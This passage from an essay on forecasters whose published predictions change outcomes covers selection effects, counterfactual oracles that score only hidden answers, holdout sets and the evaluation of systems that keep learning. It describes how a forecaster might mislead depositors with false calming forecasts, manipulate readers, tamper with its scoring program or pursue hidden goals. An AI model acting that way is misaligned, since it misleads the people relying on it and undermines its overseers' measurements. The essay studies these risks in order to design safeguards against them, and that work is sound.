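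People can also choose the evidence to get a particular answer. A bank's rival could plant alarming stories, or a user could attach only the reports that support a warning. The query could correct for this by describing how the reports were selected, but someone trying to manipulate the forecast would leave that out. Bengio and colleagues place prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads, outside the scope of their 2026 safety argument, so their guarantees assume that someone else has dealt with it.

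### Safeguards and their costs

An operator could break the loop completely by using only evidence from before the first forecast was published, but the answers would become outdated, and the cutoff is hard to enforce. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) audits Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389. The filters let later information through, for instance when a website had updated an old page, and this made forecasts on past questions look much more accurate than they were.

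Screening the results with another model helps, but it also removes a lot of good material. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates that 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the cutoff. If these leaks were independent, a forecast based on 50 results would have a 56% chance of including at least one. The report's screening was deliberately strict, and about 80% of the forecasts it removed had no leak. Screening for echoes of a system's own forecasts would probably be harder, because an article can repeat a forecast without any date or name that identifies it.

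A less drastic option is to leave the network's past forecasts out of the query and supply only the outcomes. This prevents copying and removes the most direct form of the self-evidence error, but it also hides the cause of the outcomes. As the share of heavy weeks rises from 8% to 12.5%, the network may attribute the rise to depositors becoming more nervous for some other reason. If the service then stopped publishing, the network would still forecast 12.5%, although the true rate would fall to 5%.

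Including the forecasts and marking them as interventions avoids that mistake, but it conflicts with the advice to leave the AI out of its own queries. The scaffold could attribute the forecasts to a named service without stating that the network produces them, though a capable network might still infer this. The operator therefore has to weigh better estimates of how depositors react against a greater risk of situational awareness.

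The operator can also measure the reaction directly by publishing forecasts for only some of the banks, chosen at random. If 500 banks receive a published forecast of 5% and 500 do not, about 40 in the published group and 25 in the other will have a heavy week. A month of data would make the difference clear. However, many clients would go without a public forecast, and the comparison fails if depositors at the other banks hear the news and panic too.

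Keeping scores out of a forecaster's queries sacrifices little, because the operator can still use them to monitor accuracy, but it does give up improvements of the kind Song and colleagues found. Where the network needs to learn from earlier attempts, a written summary may be safer than the attempts themselves. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, replacing the stored programs with a summary of what had gone wrong cut the rate of copying to about 12%, below the rate with no history. The summary may still contain the model's own mistakes, though, and later queries will repeat them.

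The essay experiment suggests that a guardrail should judge each forecast without seeing the conversation that led to it, because the judge that didn't see it stayed close to the human scores. But a guardrail with no history cannot detect harm that builds up over many releases, such as ten forecasts that each raise the log-odds of a bank run by 0.2. The guardrail therefore needs a record of what the system has published and how people reacted, but not the arguments and scores that the forecaster received.

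## Does the separation hold when the predictor is eventually replaced by a retrained one?

A frozen forecaster that has never encountered digital deposits will eventually need a replacement. Under the Scientist AI rules that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026, developers may add outcomes they observe after a release to a larger dataset and train a later version on it. Each training run still has a fixed dataset, so no network can improve its score by changing the records it trains on. But later datasets contain more and more events that earlier versions influenced. People also decide which version to release and when to replace it, and those decisions can favor versions that influence events, even if the training program never does.

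### Three versions of one forecaster

Suppose a service publishes weekly forecasts for 1,000 banks and retrains its forecaster once a year. Version 1 learns from years without published forecasts, in which 5% of weeks had heavy withdrawals, so it forecasts 5%. Depositors react to the forecasts, and 8% of the next year's weeks have heavy withdrawals. The service adds that year's 52,000 weekly records to the dataset and trains version 2.

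If the new records contain only outcomes and version 2 is fitted to the latest year, it forecasts 8%, and later versions slowly approach the performatively stable forecast of 12.5%. If each record also includes what the service published, version 2 can estimate how strongly depositors react and forecast 12.5% immediately. Another year of records can then be used to check this when version 3 is trained.

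So far, version 1 has influenced its successors only through evidence. All the candidate networks in the second run train on the same 52,000 records, and training doesn't reward a candidate for any calming effect its predictions would have on depositors. Bengio and colleagues add that a predictor gains nothing in its current training run by manipulating the data for a future one.

Their safety theorem, however, covers only a single predictor. If each training run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, a thousand runs have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing at least one. This bound requires the theorem's conditions to hold in every run.

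How each training run starts also matters. If version 2 starts from random weights, only the dataset connects it to version 1. Developers could save computing power by continuing from version 1's weights, but version 2 would then keep some of version 1's learned tendencies as well as its records.

### What happens as the interval shrinks

The rules set no minimum time between runs. The service could retrain every month, every week or after every outcome, and call each update a new run with its own fixed dataset. If each run also started from the previous run's weights, this would be online learning.

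A shorter interval between refits speeds up the influence through evidence, because nine weekly refits have the same effect as nine yearly ones, but it does not by itself reward steering.

The greater danger is having more occasions to choose between versions. If an operator tries two versions and keeps the one with the better live results, this can at most double the probability that the version in use has a particular trait, such as a habit of calming depositors with false forecasts, because the trait has two chances to appear. If each new pair builds on the version kept before, ten yearly choices can multiply the probability by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A one-in-a-million trait would still be unlikely. With weekly choices over the same ten years, the limit rises to 2⁵²⁰, which is too high to rule out even very rare traits.

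Measuring performance over shorter periods is not a reliable remedy. It failed with population-based training, but it worked when Krueger and colleagues used a different outer program, which adjusted the learners according to their total reward over a number of steps. Those learners gave up present reward for future reward only when the total covered more than one step.

### How people bring selection back

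Suppose the service has two candidates for its next release, one that always reports 0% and one that always reports 12.5%. The table gives the average squared errors of both candidates, and of a forecaster that always reports 5%, on three sets of weeks.

| Weeks used for scoring | Always 0% | Always 5% | Always 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any forecast was published | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.053 |
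| Live, each on the weeks it influenced | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.109 |
| While the service published 12.5% | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.109 |

The two candidates are almost tied on the old records. If the developer tries each at 500 banks for a year and keeps the one that performs better, the false forecast of 0% wins easily. Almost all of its lead comes from the effect of publishing the forecast. This can happen even if the developer sincerely wants accurate forecasts and the training program followed every rule.

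Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that a better method of fitting a risk score can produce worse measured performance once doctors act on the scores. They warn that a hospital comparing scores in live use might therefore keep an old one when a better one is available.

The same problem can arise even when nobody changes the weights. A developer who tries 20 prompts on live forecasts may end up with one that tells the model not to alarm readers. A filter that removes worrying news reports might lower the published forecast from 12.5% to 5%, which would reduce the live error from 0.109 to 0.075. Testing the prompts and filters on old questions would remove this advantage, though a filter could still do well on those questions by accident.

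Even the timing of retraining can favor one version of a predictor over another, without anyone comparing them. Suppose an operator replaces a bank's forecaster after any year in which its average squared error exceeds 0.08, and each replacement is equally likely to be the 0% version or the 12.5% version. By chance, the 0% version exceeds the limit in about 12% of years, while the 12.5% version does so in about 79%. In the long run, the bank will use the 0% version about 87% of the time.

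A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes an extreme version of this rule. A program leaves a model unchanged whenever the model succeeds and randomises its weights whenever it fails. Given enough time, the program should end up with a model that keeps succeeding, by whatever means, if one exists.

Bengio and colleagues' formal rule against selecting predictors for their effects does not explicitly cover trials, prompts, filters or replacement dates. To get the rule's protection, an operator has to apply it to these as well, although people who had no part in training are often responsible for them.

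### Labels and fixed comparisons

Choosing versions on fixed records removes the reward for steering, but the comparison can still favor the wrong version. On the records from before any release, the 0% version narrowly beats the 12.5% version, because the 12.5% forecast is correct for weeks after the service publishes 12.5%, and in those records it had published nothing. The developer should therefore use those records to compare each candidate's forecast for when the service publishes nothing. A candidate that models depositors correctly will forecast 5% and beat the 0% version.

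Without labels, a version tends to score better on records collected while it was in use. The table's first row would also describe a year of publishing 0%, since 5% of weeks are heavy then too. On those records, the 0% version beats the 12.5% version. After a year of publishing 12.5%, the 12.5% version wins. A developer comparing only these two versions on last year's records would therefore keep whichever was used first.

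Labels are most useful when the published forecasts vary. If the service has published 12.5% for years, its recent records are equally consistent with depositors reacting at a strength of 0.6 and with depositors ignoring the forecasts in a world where 12.5% of weeks are heavy anyway. Older records can settle the matter only if nothing else has changed. If the self-consistent forecast later rises to 15%, the underlying rate may have risen from 5% to 6%, or the strength of the reaction from 0.6 to 0.67. Liley and colleagues describe the same difficulty in separating drift from the effects of a model, and say that resolving it will generally require more frequent observations.

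In hospitals, it can be hard even to label which treatments a risk score caused. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, point out that a doctor's decision may depend only partly on the score. Even a complete record of treatments would not show this influence.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a way for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, to learn from new events without being rewarded for influence. They assumed that the oracle is extremely intelligent and would manipulate its readers if that increased its reward.

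After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people read it, and the oracle receives no reward. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

R = I · S(F, o),

where F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. Only hidden answers can earn a reward, and a hidden answer cannot affect the outcome through its readers. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

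*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the method as two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one where they do not. The reward depends only on the world where no one reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people do.

For the bank, hiding forecasts would reverse the result of the live trial. On unread weeks, a forecast of 5% has an error of 0.0475, compared with 0.050 for a forecast of 0% and 0.053 for one of 12.5%. But one bank would need more than a century to collect enough unread weeks to confirm this. The operator needs about 300 of them to show at two standard errors that 5% scores better than 0%, and hiding 5% of weekly forecasts yields only about 2.6 a year. A service with 1,000 similar banks could collect 300 in about six weeks.

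The forecaster also learns what happens when nobody sees its forecasts. It learns to report 5%, but when the service publishes that number, 8% of weeks are heavy. Armstrong and O'Rorke showed this effect with 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company earned a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. They trained a small network only on hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published forecasts.

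The operator can avoid this by also giving later versions the labelled records of published weeks as evidence, as long as training treats those outcomes as fixed. Random hiding provides the necessary variation in the labels. The operator can then choose between versions by their scores on unread weeks, and the scaffold can still publish 12.5%.

### Objections and later variants

The choice of which answers to hide has to be unpredictable. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano describes a related method that randomly selects cases to become training data after the system has answered, so the system can't behave well only on the cases that will be used for training. Choosing unpredictably ensures that the hidden and published questions are alike, but their outcomes may still differ because publication can change them.

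*Counterfactual Oracles* notes that the method is a form of online learning and lists several open problems. The system may perform badly while it adjusts to a change in the world. If it predicts that a hostile group will gain control of the scoring, it may start giving answers that suit that group. Training may also produce a network that pursues something other than a good score on the current question. Another commenter objects that the scoring program runs on a physical machine, so a capable enough system might tamper with it. The reply in the discussion is that gradient descent would not train a network to do this, though a network might acquire the tendency some other way. Both points seem right, and they suggest that hiding answers is better at removing a known reward for influence than at containing a system that already has its own goals.

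The method also fails if someone else answers the question. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against asking a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the outcome may then depend on the second answer. Competing services would create this problem unintentionally. Suppose two services each independently hide 5% of their forecasts, and depositors react equally to either service. When one hides a forecast, the other still publishes 95% of the time. If each trains on the weeks when its own forecast was hidden, their forecasts will settle at about 11.6% instead of 5%. They could avoid this by hiding their forecasts in the same weeks, since independent draws would hide both in only one week in 400.

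*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) presents a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so real users would still get answers. The quality of the forecast would depend on how well the system models that world, and the operator would no longer have data from real weeks when answers went unread to check the model against.

### Holding out patients

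Medical statisticians developed a similar idea for risk scores. A hospital randomly chooses some patients and calculates no score for them, rather than calculating one and hiding it. Doctors treat them according to ordinary good practice, and developers train the next version on these patients' records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this group a *holdout set*.

Learning about a world without forecasts is a drawback for the bank, but it helps doctors, who need to know a patient's risk without the extra treatment when deciding whether to give it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. A stable score might settle at 30%, which would match the risk after a mild treatment but hide how much the patient needed a stronger one.

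The main cost is that patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score. With N patients in total and n in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n training records. Suppose there are 100,000 patients, and a perfect score would prevent one serious illness per 100. Suppose also that training on n records causes 10/n extra illnesses per scored patient, compared with a perfect score. The best holdout size is then 10,000, with about 190 more illnesses than if everyone had a perfect score. Holding out 5,000 or 20,000 would raise that number to about 240.

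Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the excess loss can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the population grows a thousandfold, the excess loss grows only a hundredfold, compared with at least a thousandfold if the hospital either never updates the score or retrains it on patients whose treatment the score influenced. The proof assumes, among other things, that conditions change gradually and that the loss from a bad score is proportional to its squared error.

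Cost grows most slowly when the size of each holdout set and the number of updates both grow in proportion to N^(1/3). Ignoring constants, a health system with a million patients a year would make 100 updates a year, each using 100 held-out patients. A health system can therefore retrain a score often and still keep the score's influence out of its training data, as long as nobody chooses between versions by their live results.

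Withholding a useful score is ethically difficult. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternative is often a less accurate score for everyone, but they acknowledge that in some settings withholding it from even one patient would be unacceptable. It is also not enough to use untreated patients who received a score, since the score may be why doctors did not treat them. Doctors may also learn how the score works and apply what they learned to held-out patients. A hospital could assign some doctors only to held-out patients, but this would not help if those doctors had already learned from the score.

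### Assessing a system that keeps changing

Most safety tests examine one version just before its release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that this is inadequate for systems that keep learning. They distinguish three ways in which a deployed system can change:

- It can accumulate information within a conversation.
- It can store information outside the network and retrieve it in later conversations.
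- It can change its own weights in response to experience.

As of 2026, the first two are in wide use, in products such as chatbots with memory, while automatic weight changes after release are still a research topic. So when companies update a system by releasing new versions, people still have time between training runs to examine the next version. The system's stored memories can change much sooner.

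Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as it learns. Evaluators would run a copy through many simulated conversations with users who react to its answers, pausing its learning at intervals to test its abilities and how it tends to behave. They would use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change. Their proposal excludes new versions that a company releases deliberately, but the reasoning also applies to a series of forecasters trained on data that earlier forecasters influenced, because each version might pass its own test while the series moves towards a bad outcome.

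One obstacle is that a system may have several possible end points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper example, an evaluator who tried only starting forecasts between 5% and 50% would see every series end at 10%, and might conclude that the system was safe without ever discovering the series that end at 90%. Another obstacle is that tiny differences in experience may grow until prediction becomes impossible. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that one pair of diverging paths can demonstrate this problem, but no number of paths that stay close together can rule it out. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common either obstacle is in real systems, and recommend starting by testing existing ones.

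They also suggest designing systems whose updates bring different paths closer together. The 1,000-bank service already does this, because every refit moves its forecast closer to 12.5%. For other systems, they suggest limiting how much experience can accumulate, or pausing and reversing the learning when a monitor detects trouble.

Regulators face the same choice between judging each release and following a system as it changes. In a 2023 revision of their paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reported that the European Union required new approval for each update of a medical risk score, while the United States was moving towards overseeing a product throughout its life and allowing updates along the way. They and Liley's group warn that the American approach could miss bias that the updates introduce. Following a system over time helps only if its accuracy can be measured separately from its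 influence, for example by including people who received no score.

Developers can also end up using tests of a system's path to select which version to release. If a developer simulates ten versions of the bank forecaster and releases the one with the most accurate simulated future, the version that always reports 0% may be chosen again. Rejecting versions that cause a specified harm is easier to justify, but the developer may keep training new versions until one passes. Trying up to four versions can at most quadruple the chance of releasing one that passes because of a flaw in the test, but there is no such reassurance when an automated search tries a million. Developers should therefore record how many versions they tried. Automatic rollback needs similar care, because a rollback based on live accuracy will tend to remove honest forecasters whose warnings alarm depositors and keep the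 one that always reports 0%.
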